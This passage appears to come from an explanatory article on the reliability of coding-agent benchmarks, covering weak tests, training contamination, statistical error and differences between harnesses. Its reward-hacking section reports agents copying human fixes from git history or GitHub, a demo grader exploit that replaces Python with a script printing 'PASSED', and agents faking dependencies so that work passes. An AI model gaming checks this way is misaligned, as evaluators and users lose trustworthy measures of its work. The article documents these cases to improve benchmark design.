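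The researchers then used a language model for differential testing, which meant writing tests that gave different results for the agent's patch and the gold patch. They found differences for 29.6% of the patches. One of these patches was meant to fix a SymPy function that wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when a particular setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which removed the false error but also let SymPy accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

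A patch can differ from the gold patch and still be correct, so the researchers inspected 77 of the differing patches by hand. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that they were sure 22 were incorrect and four were correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Often the issue doesn't specify the correct behavior where the two patches differ. Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong and that this adds about six points to the agents' scores. The estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong, so it could be too low.

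In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write extra tests, then reviewed by hand any case where the gold patch and an agent's patch gave different results. They found inadequate tests in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and their new tests rejected 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on these tasks. In a different task from the original SWE-bench, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The original test used data with values missing from both columns, so an agent's patch passed even though it crashed when only one column had a gap.

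Yu and colleagues also found an error in the program that reads the test results. Django sometimes prints a test's description on a separate line, and the program treated the description as the test's name. After they corrected this and similar errors, 79 more patches changed from passing to failing.

*SWE-ABS* used a more aggressive method, in which a language model wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed the existing tests, then wrote new tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, far more than UTBoost had. The new tests rejected 20% of the top 30 agents' patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041) and cut the leading agent's score from 78.8% to 62.2%.

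Some of those rejections may be unfair. In one example, Django had to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original test tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. The new test uses a number as the password, and those patches fail. They are wrong only if a programmer should have expected a numeric password, and the issue asked just for a change in how Django passes the password.

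In Aggarwal and Hu's study, loosening the tests raised the top agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points. *SWE-ABS* tightened the tests, which lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points. Both changes can improve a benchmark, because its tests may be too strict for some tasks and too lenient for others. But if an issue doesn't specify the correct behavior, no set of tests can determine whether a patch is correct.

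### Agents that earn the score without doing the task

Reward hacking is when an agent gets a high score by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the work. Some of the easiest methods involve finding the published solution during the test. The original SWE-bench Pro environments contained each project's full history, including the human fix. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 retrieved the fix from that history in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. This accounted for about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never retrieved the fix this way.

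Internet access creates the same opportunity. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied human solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

Agents can also interfere with the grader. The original SWE-bench Pro ran its tests in the same environment where the agent had worked. To show the danger, Dan and colleagues wrote a simple program that got full marks without changing any of the project's code. It replaced Python itself with a script that printed "PASSED". A few real agents did something less blatant. When they couldn't download a component that the software needed, they built a fake one outside the project's files, and their solutions passed. Those scores were also wrong, though the agents may only have been trying to get the software to run.

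Dan and colleagues now let agents connect only to the model itself, and they apply each finished patch to a fresh copy of the environment before running the tests. The fresh copy doesn't include fake components from outside the patch, so solutions that relied on them fail. A patch can still contain a fake component, so the researchers also search the patches for signs of one.

Such defenses work less well for open-ended tasks, where the score is a speed or an error rate. Some rules for these tasks, such as RE-Bench's ban on certain operations, may be impossible to check automatically, so METR re-scores suspect runs by hand. Manual review can catch tricks that nobody anticipated, but only if reviewers notice them and agree on what counts as cheating. Cheating is easier to judge when the instructions clearly state what is off limits.

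### A checking procedure

Designers can catch many of these faults before they publish a benchmark. The easiest check is to run the grader on the reference solution, which should pass, and on the untouched code, which should fail. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the graders for several tasks in one collection rejected correct reference solutions because part of the grading system ran at the wrong time.

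Showing that a task can be solved from its instructions requires an attempt by someone who hasn't seen the solution or the tests, because a passing reference solution doesn't show this. After the audits, Dan and colleagues had engineers correct the instructions, and a second engineer then wrote a solution from the new text alone. They kept the correction only if that solution passed the hidden tests. METR's successful baselines provide similar evidence for its own tasks.

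A person who solves the task may happen to make the same choices as the original programmer, so designers should also run the grader on several correct solutions that work in different ways. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, a 2026 audit of the SWE-Gym collection of training tasks, allowed its AI models to call a test too strict only if they wrote an alternative fix and showed that the test rejected it. The models did so for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, although on 128 of these only one of the two model families upheld the verdict.

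Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), who work at the software company Tessl, suggest in *Position* that benchmark designers who keep a single reference solution should list which of its behaviors are required and which are incidental, then test only the required ones.

Deliberately bad solutions test whether the grader accepts work it should reject. Useful ones include a patch that handles only the example in the issue, one that hides an error message without fixing its cause, and a program that prints a passing result. Each should fail to do something the instructions clearly require. Otherwise, a test added to reject it may also reject correct work.

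Designers should then run the strongest available models and read their failures. Dan and colleagues first had an AI agent compare each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution, which led them to flag 161 tasks. They found 39 more by reading strong agents' failed attempts, because some faults only become visible when an agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Designers also need to read some of the successes, or they will find only the faults that lower scores. Automated audits help designers decide where to look, but they miss some faults. In *Benchmarks as Software*, an automated audit flagged 14 of 34 tasks, 12 of them correctly, but overlooked several other faulty tasks, including one with a wrong reference answer.

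When a task is faulty, the designer can repair or remove it. Where a task's instructions and tests disagreed, Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions if those were at fault, and removed most tasks whose tests were at fault. They never edited the tests to match the instructions, because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Repairs are hard to get right, since adding a missing requirement can give away the solution. In the SWE-Gym audit, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed a second round of checks.

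Designers should publish each change and give the revised benchmark a new version number, because a repair can raise scores without any change in the models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on the original SWE-bench Pro, and its successor Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% on the revised version. A reader who didn't know about the repairs would credit the newer model with the whole increase, though at least part of it came from better instructions and graders.

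## Testing whether models have already seen the answers

Even perfect grading can't distinguish a fix that an agent worked out from one it remembered from training. Contamination, which is a model's exposure to benchmark tasks or their solutions during training, is hard to avoid when tasks come from public code. Every later version of the software contains the human fix, the issue and its discussion stay on GitHub, and the release notes describe the change. Once a benchmark comes out, people share its tasks online. *TensorBench* (2026) adds that records of agents' attempts, including successful patches, can enter later training data.

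AI companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't search it for benchmark tasks. StarCoder, an open coding model, is an exception, and researchers who searched its training data found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified there, according to Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan's *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025). A match doesn't show that the model memorized the task, however. Some statistical tests measure how predictable a text is to a model, but *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) notes that they need probabilities that most commercial models don't provide. Most tests for contamination therefore rely on what models write.

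Models can also look up answers during the test. Researchers can measure the effect of this by blocking access, but they can't similarly remove what a model learned in training. Dan and colleagues report that when one group blocked code-hosting sites and hid test files on SWE-bench Pro, 186 of a model's passes became failures and only 15 failures became passes.

### What a model might remember

A model that has memorized a task's patch can pass the task without understanding the problem. The memorized patch helps only on that task, so the score overstates how well the model would handle a new bug in the same project.

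A model may instead have been trained on material about a later version of the software. For example, a model working on a 2020 copy of Django may have been trained on the 2023 documentation, which describes features the 2020 copy lacks. This helps most when the tests require a detail the task description omits, such as the name the developers chose for a new setting.

Familiarity with a repository is more general than having seen a specific answer. A model that knows how Django organizes its files can quickly find the right place to edit. That knowledge is useful for work on Django, but it makes the score a poor guide to performance on private code the model has never seen.

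OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The task django-14725 shows how knowledge of a later software version can help a model. The task is to let people edit existing records through a set of forms without creating new ones. The tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2, and OpenAI concluded that the model knew the release notes. However, another model might have guessed `edit_only` because it is a natural name.

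### OpenAI's questioning experiment

In February 2026 OpenAI reported an experiment in which GPT-5 tried to get GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview to reproduce what they had memorized about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over up to 15 turns, it could change its questions, change the other model's general instructions, or write the first words of an answer for that model to continue.

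After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task the answer contained and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong". When the rating was "strong", another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. OpenAI's researchers then reviewed the strong examples they published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a new rule for valid usernames and the exact line numbers of the change from the ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in an Astropy task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2, given an ID and part of the issue's title, produced the two lines that fix django-11451, the task about unnecessary database queries at login.

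OpenAI says GPT-5.2's answer was the exact gold patch (the benchmark's reference fix), but the model put the patch's two lines one step too early, which would break logins on some websites. A model can remember the text of a fix and still get the task wrong.

The experiment can't show how many percentage points contamination adds to a score. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model recalled, and a count wouldn't be enough to work this out. A model may be able to solve a task without using its memory of it, and persistent questioning may draw out details that the model would never use in a normal test. A model that outputs no remembered details in 15 turns may still have learned something useful. OpenAI found evidence that models are more likely to solve tasks they saw in training, but doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

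In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the tasks on which models showed signs of leakage. Human experts revealed each task's description in stages and compared the models' answers with the hidden solution. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model only named an affected file or function, which it might have done from general familiarity with the project.

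### Finding the faulty file without seeing the code

An agent normally searches a repository to find the code that needs fixing. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether ten models could name the file to change when given only the issue and the project's name. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Some issues reveal which file is involved, so the researchers calculated results without those tasks. On the rest, o3 scored 70% for SWE-bench Verified, 50% for newer issues from the same projects, and 47% for issues from other popular projects, such as NumPy and pandas. Familiarity with a project should help with both old and new issues, so the 20-point drop within the same projects suggests that o3 remembered particular tasks. Clearer descriptions may explain part of the drop, since reviewers chose the Verified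 tasks for their clarity. But o3 scored 63% on other tasks from the original SWE-bench, so clarity probably doesn't explain all of it.

Liang and colleagues also removed whole functions from the code and asked models to rewrite them. They split the output into tokens, the word fragments and symbols that models process, and measured the share of five-token runs that matched the human solution. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. In another test, models saw the code just before each change and had to continue it. The models reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of the Verified tasks, although some passages may have been short enough to guess.

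Prathifkumar and colleagues compared SWE-bench Verified with SWE-rebench tasks from January and September 2025. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the right files.

| What the model saw | What counted as correct | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January | SWE-rebench, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | Every changed file | 65% | 17% | 12% |
| Issue only | At least one changed file | 73% | 35% | 34% |
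| Issue and list of files | Every changed file | 76% | 43% | 28% |
| Issue and list of files | At least one changed file | 84% | 87% | 74% |

The researchers emphasize the large gap in the first row and take it as a sign that the model had seen the Verified tasks. The last row weakens that conclusion, because once Claude could see the file names, it found at least one correct file slightly more often for the January tasks than for Verified. Much of its advantage on Verified therefore came from already knowing the file names, which an agent in a normal test can look up. The remaining gap for finding every file could mean that the newer fixes involve more files. The SWE-rebench samples were also small, with 109 tasks from January and 50 from September.

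### Comparing old, new and disguised tasks

Another approach is to compare scores on tasks from before and after a model's training. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% of 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after its release. The new tasks may be harder or have more faults, so the 30-point gap is not an estimate of contamination. Badertdinov and colleagues run every model on SWE-rebench in the same simple harness, which makes models easier to compare but doesn't make old and new tasks equally difficult.

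To avoid this problem, Chen and colleagues disguised the old tasks by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering functions within files, and rewriting code near the bug without fixing it. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. A program translated each finished patch back so that the original tests could grade it.

| Model | Original tasks | Renaming only | Full disguise |
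|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | 42.3% |

The researchers tested Gemini only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, which may explain why its score fell the most. Rewording only the issues lowered the other models' scores by at most two points, so most of the drop came from changes to the code, especially to the names in it.

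Disguising a task could also make it harder for a model that had never seen it. To check this, the researchers disguised the 110 new tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini's score stayed at 17.3%. But that is only 19 solved tasks. A loss of about a quarter, as on SWE-bench Verified, would be four or five tasks, which is small enough for chance to hide. The number of steps the agent took is better evidence. It rose by 76% on the old tasks and only 8% on the new ones, which suggests that familiar names had been saving the model a lot of searching.

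The experiment shows that familiarity helps, but it can't distinguish knowledge of a project from memory of a patch, because changing the names also means a remembered patch no longer fits. None of the four models was among the strongest available in September 2026, so the effect may be larger or smaller in leading models.

Exposure to a test's answers doesn't always raise a model's score. Anthropic found most of the questions and answers from CharXiv Reasoning, a chart-reading test, in its training data. It then rewrote 100 questions so the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. All three models it tested, including two from other companies, scored higher on the rewritten questions.

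### Scores above the share of sound tasks

Claude Mythos Preview averaged 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified over five trials, according to Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks). The model must therefore have passed at least 51 of the 82 tasks in which OpenAI's audit found serious flaws.

Memory is one possible explanation, particularly where a test requires an arbitrary detail. A model may also guess what the developers did by following a project's conventions. OpenAI accepts that some models might think to create the `get_annotation` function that one Pylint test requires. Some flagged tasks may also be solvable without memory or luck. For example, when tests cover bugs not described in the issue, an agent can pass by fixing the whole function instead of only the reported problem. Readers can't tell from the score alone how much each explanation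 contributes.

Anthropic checked for memorization by having a Claude model compare every patch with the human solution. The Claude model estimated the probability that the tested model had memorized each patch, disregarding similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A second check looked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every task on which either check had flagged any model. At Anthropic's reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which was 13.1 points on Verified, shrank by at most 3.5 points on any of the three benchmarks.

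Anthropic concludes that memorization doesn't explain the improvement, and points to similar gains on internal benchmarks that aren't in any training data. This is good evidence about the difference between the two models, but it doesn't show what either would score without contamination. The method also relies on finding similar text, so it could miss a model that remembers how a fix works but writes it differently. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder flagged tasks, because its pass rate held steady when they were included while the older models' rates fell.

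*SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a similar check of its refactoring and test-writing tasks. Passing patches shared little text with the human solutions, which makes word-for-word copying unlikely but doesn't rule out other kinds of memorization.

### Keeping tasks out of training data

Benchmark designers can make contamination less likely in several ways, but each leaves a gap.

| Defense | What it helps prevent | Remaining weakness |
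|---|---|---|
| Canary strings | Training on copies of the benchmark | The original code and pull requests don't contain the string |
| Fresh tasks | Memory of fixes made after a model's training | Newer models may have seen them, and the projects may be familiar |
| Original tasks | Learning the solution from a project's history | Tasks and solutions can spread once someone publishes them |
| Held-out repositories | Tuning models to the public tasks | Models may still know the code if it is open source |
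| Private tasks | Most exposure before testing | Tasks can leak, and outsiders can't check them |

A canary string is a unique piece of text that designers put in a benchmark's files so that AI developers can find copies of the files in their training data and remove them. It works only if people keep the string when they copy the files and developers filter for it. OpenAI recommends strict filtering and password protection for published datasets. Anthropic removes benchmark material from its training data but still saw signs of memorization in all three SWE-bench suites.

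One of those suites was SWE-bench Pro, whose designers had hoped that copyleft licenses would discourage training on the code. OpenAI's questioning experiment also found contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but much less often than in SWE-bench Verified. No model reproduced a complete gold patch. The repaired version prevents agents from looking up solutions, but most of its tasks were already public. Dan and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of them. Blocking internet access doesn't reveal how much of that score depends on memory.

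Original tasks protect best against contamination while their solutions stay private. Datacurve wrote the DeepSWE tasks from scratch but then published them, so later models could train on them. Testing behavior also helps somewhat, because many different solutions can pass, which makes remembering one less useful. Fresh tasks avoid the problem for current models, but designers have to keep replacing them, and a month's tasks may be too few to measure modest differences.

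Private tasks avoid many of these problems, but outsiders can't check them. OpenAI, Datacurve and academic researchers found faults in the SWE-bench suites because they could read the tasks and run the tests. If a model scores badly on private tasks, such as the commercial part of SWE-bench Pro, readers can't tell whether the code was unfamiliar, the work was hard or the tests were wrong. They have to trust the benchmark's owner, who may have a commercial interest in the result.

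Publishing a few sample tasks helps only if they resemble the private ones. One HCAST task's author, abstractapplic, noticed that its human times appeared to be reversed, which outsiders could easily have missed. A benchmark's owner could let independent reviewers inspect the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish retired tasks, so that outsiders can check old scores without exposing the current test.

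## Estimating the error from few tasks, similar tasks and different harnesses

Even with fair graders and no leaked answers, a benchmark score is only an estimate, because another set of equally good tasks would have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically falls from the value that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would give. For a pass rate p on n unrelated tasks,

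standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The true value is usually within two standard errors of the measured one, and a 95% confidence interval covers about that range. An 80% pass rate on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, so its interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%.

Many of the newer suites are much smaller. GPT-6 Astra's score of 74.1% on DeepSWE's 113 tasks has a standard error of about four points. Its score of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks has a standard error of about six points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 70%.

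### Why 500 tasks can count as 165

The formula assumes that results on different tasks are independent, which isn't true of tasks from the same repository. An agent that handles Django's code well has an advantage on every Django task, so the hundredth Django task adds less information than the first.

The usual measure of this similarity is the within-group correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two results from the same group are no more alike than two from different groups, and 1 if an agent always passes or fails a whole group together. For equal groups of m tasks,

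design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective number of tasks = n / design effect

Suppose, for illustration, that 500 tasks come from 12 repositories of equal size, about 42 tasks each, and that the correlation ρ is 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 40.7 × 0.05, or about 3, so the 500 tasks carry as much information as about 165 unrelated ones. At an 80% pass rate, the standard error is 3.1 points instead of 1.8.

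Even a correlation as small as 0.05 has a large effect on the error, because the formula multiplies the correlation by the size of the group. In this example, a correlation of 0.05 means the agent's underlying pass rate varies between repositories with a standard deviation of about nine points, so it might be 71% on one project and 89% on another. That much variation is plausible for projects as different as a website toolkit and an astronomy library.

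The design effect is larger for SWE-bench Verified than in this example because its group sizes are so unequal. When group sizes differ, m is the sum of the squared sizes divided by the total number of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, m is 129, largely because 231 of its tasks come from Django. With the same correlation, the design effect is 7.4, the effective number of tasks is 67, and the standard error is 4.9 points. DeepSWE's effective number of tasks is close to its actual 113, since those tasks cover 91 repositories. If the assumed correlation is about right, DeepSWE's 113 tasks provide more information about how an agent will do on an unfamiliar project than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

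Which standard error to use depends on the claim. For a claim about future issues from the same 12 projects in the same proportions, 1.8 points is about right, because the claim doesn't extend to other repositories. A claim about Python projects in general needs the larger figure. Comparisons between models on the same tasks are more precise than either figure suggests, because the models share much of the error.

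### What repeated runs can fix

Running each task several times reduces the error from luck in individual attempts, but not the error from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. Suppose an agent always passes 350 of 500 unrelated tasks, always fails 50, and passes the other 100 half the time. Its average score is 80%. With one run per task, the standard error is 1.8 points. Five runs per task reduce it to about 1.55, and no number of runs can bring it below about 1.5. Doubling the number of tasks would reduce it to 1.3 with one run each.

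Repeated runs help more when someone compares two versions of an agent on the same tasks. In this example, chance alone moves the score by about one point from one full run to the next. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a two-point gain from a new prompt could easily be luck. Averaging five runs of each version reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points.

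In a reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian used a model in which an AI's repeated runs on the same task are correlated, even after allowing for the task's difficulty and the AI's general ability, because a task may happen to suit one AI and not another. If that correlation were 0.5, six runs, which evaluators sometimes treat as six separate pieces of evidence, would provide only as much information as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent runs.

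### METR's weights and resampling

METR's suite has the same problem with task families. The 228 tasks in its January 2026 version belong to 79 families. METR gives each task in a family of n a weight of 1/√n, which is a compromise between weighting all tasks equally and weighting all families equally. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks, rather than 16 under equal task weights or one under equal family weights.

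METR's square-root rule counts a family of 16 tasks as four, which is the effective number of tasks if the correlation within the family is 0.2. It counts a family of four as two, which is right if the correlation is one third. METR didn't estimate these correlations, so the rule is only a rough correction, but Kwa and colleagues found that their trend hardly depended on the weights. The same rule would cut Django's share of SWE-bench Verified from 46% to 24%.

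Weights keep large families from dominating an estimate. To measure how uncertain the estimate is, METR uses a bootstrap, a method that imitates drawing new data by resampling the existing data. It works in three stages:

1. Draw families at random until there are as many as in the real suite. Each draw is from the full list, so some families appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
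3. Within each chosen task, draw runs in the same way.

METR then calculates the time horizon from the resampled data. Kwa and colleagues repeated the resampling and calculation 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Resampling only the runs would account for luck between attempts but not for the choice of tasks. If tasks were resampled without grouping them by family, crosswords of different sizes would be treated as unrelated tasks.

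The bootstrap treats the human time for each task as exact. When ErnestScribbler added uncertainty about those times, the intervals for models' horizons widened by 14%. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Resampling also can't reveal a mistake in the analysis, since every repetition uses the same program. In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its curve fitting that had affected its measurements.

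With so few tasks, a simpler curve may be more accurate. METR's standard method fits each model's curve with its own steepness. Nguyen and Fithian compared this with a version in which all models share one steepness, which METR had already tried in a research note. The shared version predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures. The differences in steepness fitted by the standard method apparently reflect noise more than real differences between models.

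### How much METR's estimates moved in January 2026

METR's January 2026 update shows how changing the tasks can affect the estimates. The new suite kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, some of them revised, and added 73. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. The table compares METR's estimates for seven models, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

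| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
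| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |

The models had not changed. On the old suite, GPT-5's horizon was 47% longer than o3's, so revising the suite moved GPT-5's estimate by more than the gap between the two models. Most of the new estimates are within the old intervals, but GPT-4 1106's is just below its old lower limit.

Adding more long tasks made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 more precise, lowering the upper limit of its interval from 21 hours to 12. The upper limit is still more than four times the lower limit, and the bootstrap doesn't account for most of the long tasks having estimated times.

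The estimated trend also became steeper, because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose. For models released since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raised estimated growth from about 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year. For models released since 2024, it dropped from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for the three earliest models.

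METR notes that 131 days is within the old confidence interval of 129 to 211. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval reflects how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of these tasks were the same. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it attributes to having no rigid rule for choosing them. The two suites therefore measure slightly different things, and combining horizons from both can create or hide a change in the trend.

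### The 16-hour ceiling

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already called the new suite nearly saturated. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. The interval is so wide that Opus 4.6 might already have passed 24 hours in February.

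In May, METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. It had just tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Five tasks are too few for a reliable estimate, as a rough calculation shows. If an agent's true success rate on tasks of that length is 50%, its measured rate on five unrelated tasks has a standard error of 22 points. Measuring one standard error too high, 72% instead of 50%, would triple the estimated horizon on a curve with a steepness of 0.86, the value used in the earlier example. METR's actual fit also uses the shorter tasks, which helps, but the estimate then depends heavily on whether the curve has the right shape for tasks longer than most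 of those in the data.

High reliability is hard to measure. METR doesn't report the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, because estimating it would take many more short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the estimate.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, under a title which says that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. He also reports that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is between the two recent doubling times from the January suite. However, Newsroom America describes the human times for the added tasks as estimates, so the new suite covers longer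 tasks but still has the old one's main weakness.

### How few tasks decide the result

*How to game the METR plot*, a blog post from late 2025, argues that people were drawing huge conclusions from very few tasks. The best models' time horizons that year were between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon.

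The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of the tasks that were one to two hours long. METR still estimated its horizon at only 59 minutes, because the model failed every task between two and four hours, which pulled the fitted curve down. That range had only six tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, and the post suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training its models for such work for safety reasons.

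METR had also published a short description of each HCAST task, so a company that wanted a longer horizon could train its models on cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems without seeing the private tasks. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. AI companies have other reasons to train for these skills, and the post says horizons may then improve faster than ability on other work.

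A commenter on the post showed that the method turns small differences in pass rate into large differences in time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 passed about 75% of METR's tasks, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%, yet at the time Opus 4.5's horizon was roughly twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. A sampling error of a few percentage points in the pass rate can therefore look like a large difference in ability.

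The post's more technical objection was that METR's S-shaped curve almost guarantees an exponential trend. Commenters largely answered this. A METR employee fitted a different curve and still found exponential growth. The employee attributed this to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter estimated each horizon using only tasks of about the same length, which made the intervals somewhat wider but left the overall trend similar.

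A researcher who worked on METR's 2025 study put the limited number and range of tasks near the top of a list of reasons why people overrate time horizons. The small sample is a good reason to distrust the ranking of two models with similar horizons, but a weaker reason to doubt the long-run trend, because the trend covers models whose horizons range from seconds to hours.

### The same model in nine harnesses

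All these calculations hold the agent fixed, but changing the harness can shift a score by more than the sampling error. Gorinova and colleagues collected nine results for Claude Opus 4.6 from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

| Harness | Developer | Score | Reported margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | ForgeCode | 79.8% | ±1.6 |
| Capy | Capy | 75.3% | ±2.4 |
| Terminus-KIRA | KRAFTON AI | 74.7% | ±2.6 |
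| TongAgents | Bigai | 71.9% | ±2.7 |
| Droid | Factory | 69.9% | ±2.5 |
| Crux | Roam | 66.9% | – |
| Mux | Coder | 66.5% | ±2.5 |
| Terminus 2 | Terminal-Bench | 62.9% | ±2.7 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 58.0% | ±2.9 |

The margins of error are too narrow to include the uncertainty from which tasks were chosen for the benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and a 70% score on that many tasks has a standard error of nearly five points. The margins probably reflect only variation between runs, which is the relevant kind when every harness attempts the same tasks. The 22-point gap between the top and bottom rows is far too large to be explained by that variation.

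Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, came last. That doesn't mean it is the worst for everyday programming, because developers choose which results to submit to a leaderboard, and some may have adjusted their harnesses to suit Terminal-Bench. Someone who reads that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.8% and then uses it in Claude Code is using a different system from the one that produced that score.

Giving every model the same harness doesn't fully solve the problem, because a harness can suit one model better than another. For example, a company may have trained its model to use tools in a particular way. Fan and colleagues, whom Gorinova and colleagues cite, found that the same harness could be three to seven times as effective with some models as with others for a given number of tokens. Using a common harness shows how models perform under the same conditions, while using the best available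 harness for each model comes closer to showing what each can do. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can rank models differently.

METR ran into a smaller version of this problem when it moved from Vivaria, the evaluation software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. It tested some models with both, and the table shows their horizons in minutes.

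| Model | Vivaria, old tasks | Inspect, old tasks | Vivaria, new suite | Inspect, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | – |

METR compared the scores task by task on the old suite and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria than under Inspect. It concluded that both were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including the wording of its prompts. On the new suite, o3's disadvantage under Inspect disappeared, so the earlier gap may have depended on the particular tasks. The largest increase in the table, 42 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, was not statistically significant. METR attributes most of the January changes to the new tasks and to chance, and only a small part to the software.

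### Budgets and machines

Evaluators also usually limit agents' tokens, running time or spending, and a low limit makes them fail tasks they would have finished with more. The $2 limit per task on SWE-bench Pro, for example, lowered GPT-5's score by about 16 points. METR limits tokens and time, and checks after the runs whether the model had enough tokens. Many models also have a setting for how much computation they put into an answer, so two scores for the same model in the same harness may still not be comparable.

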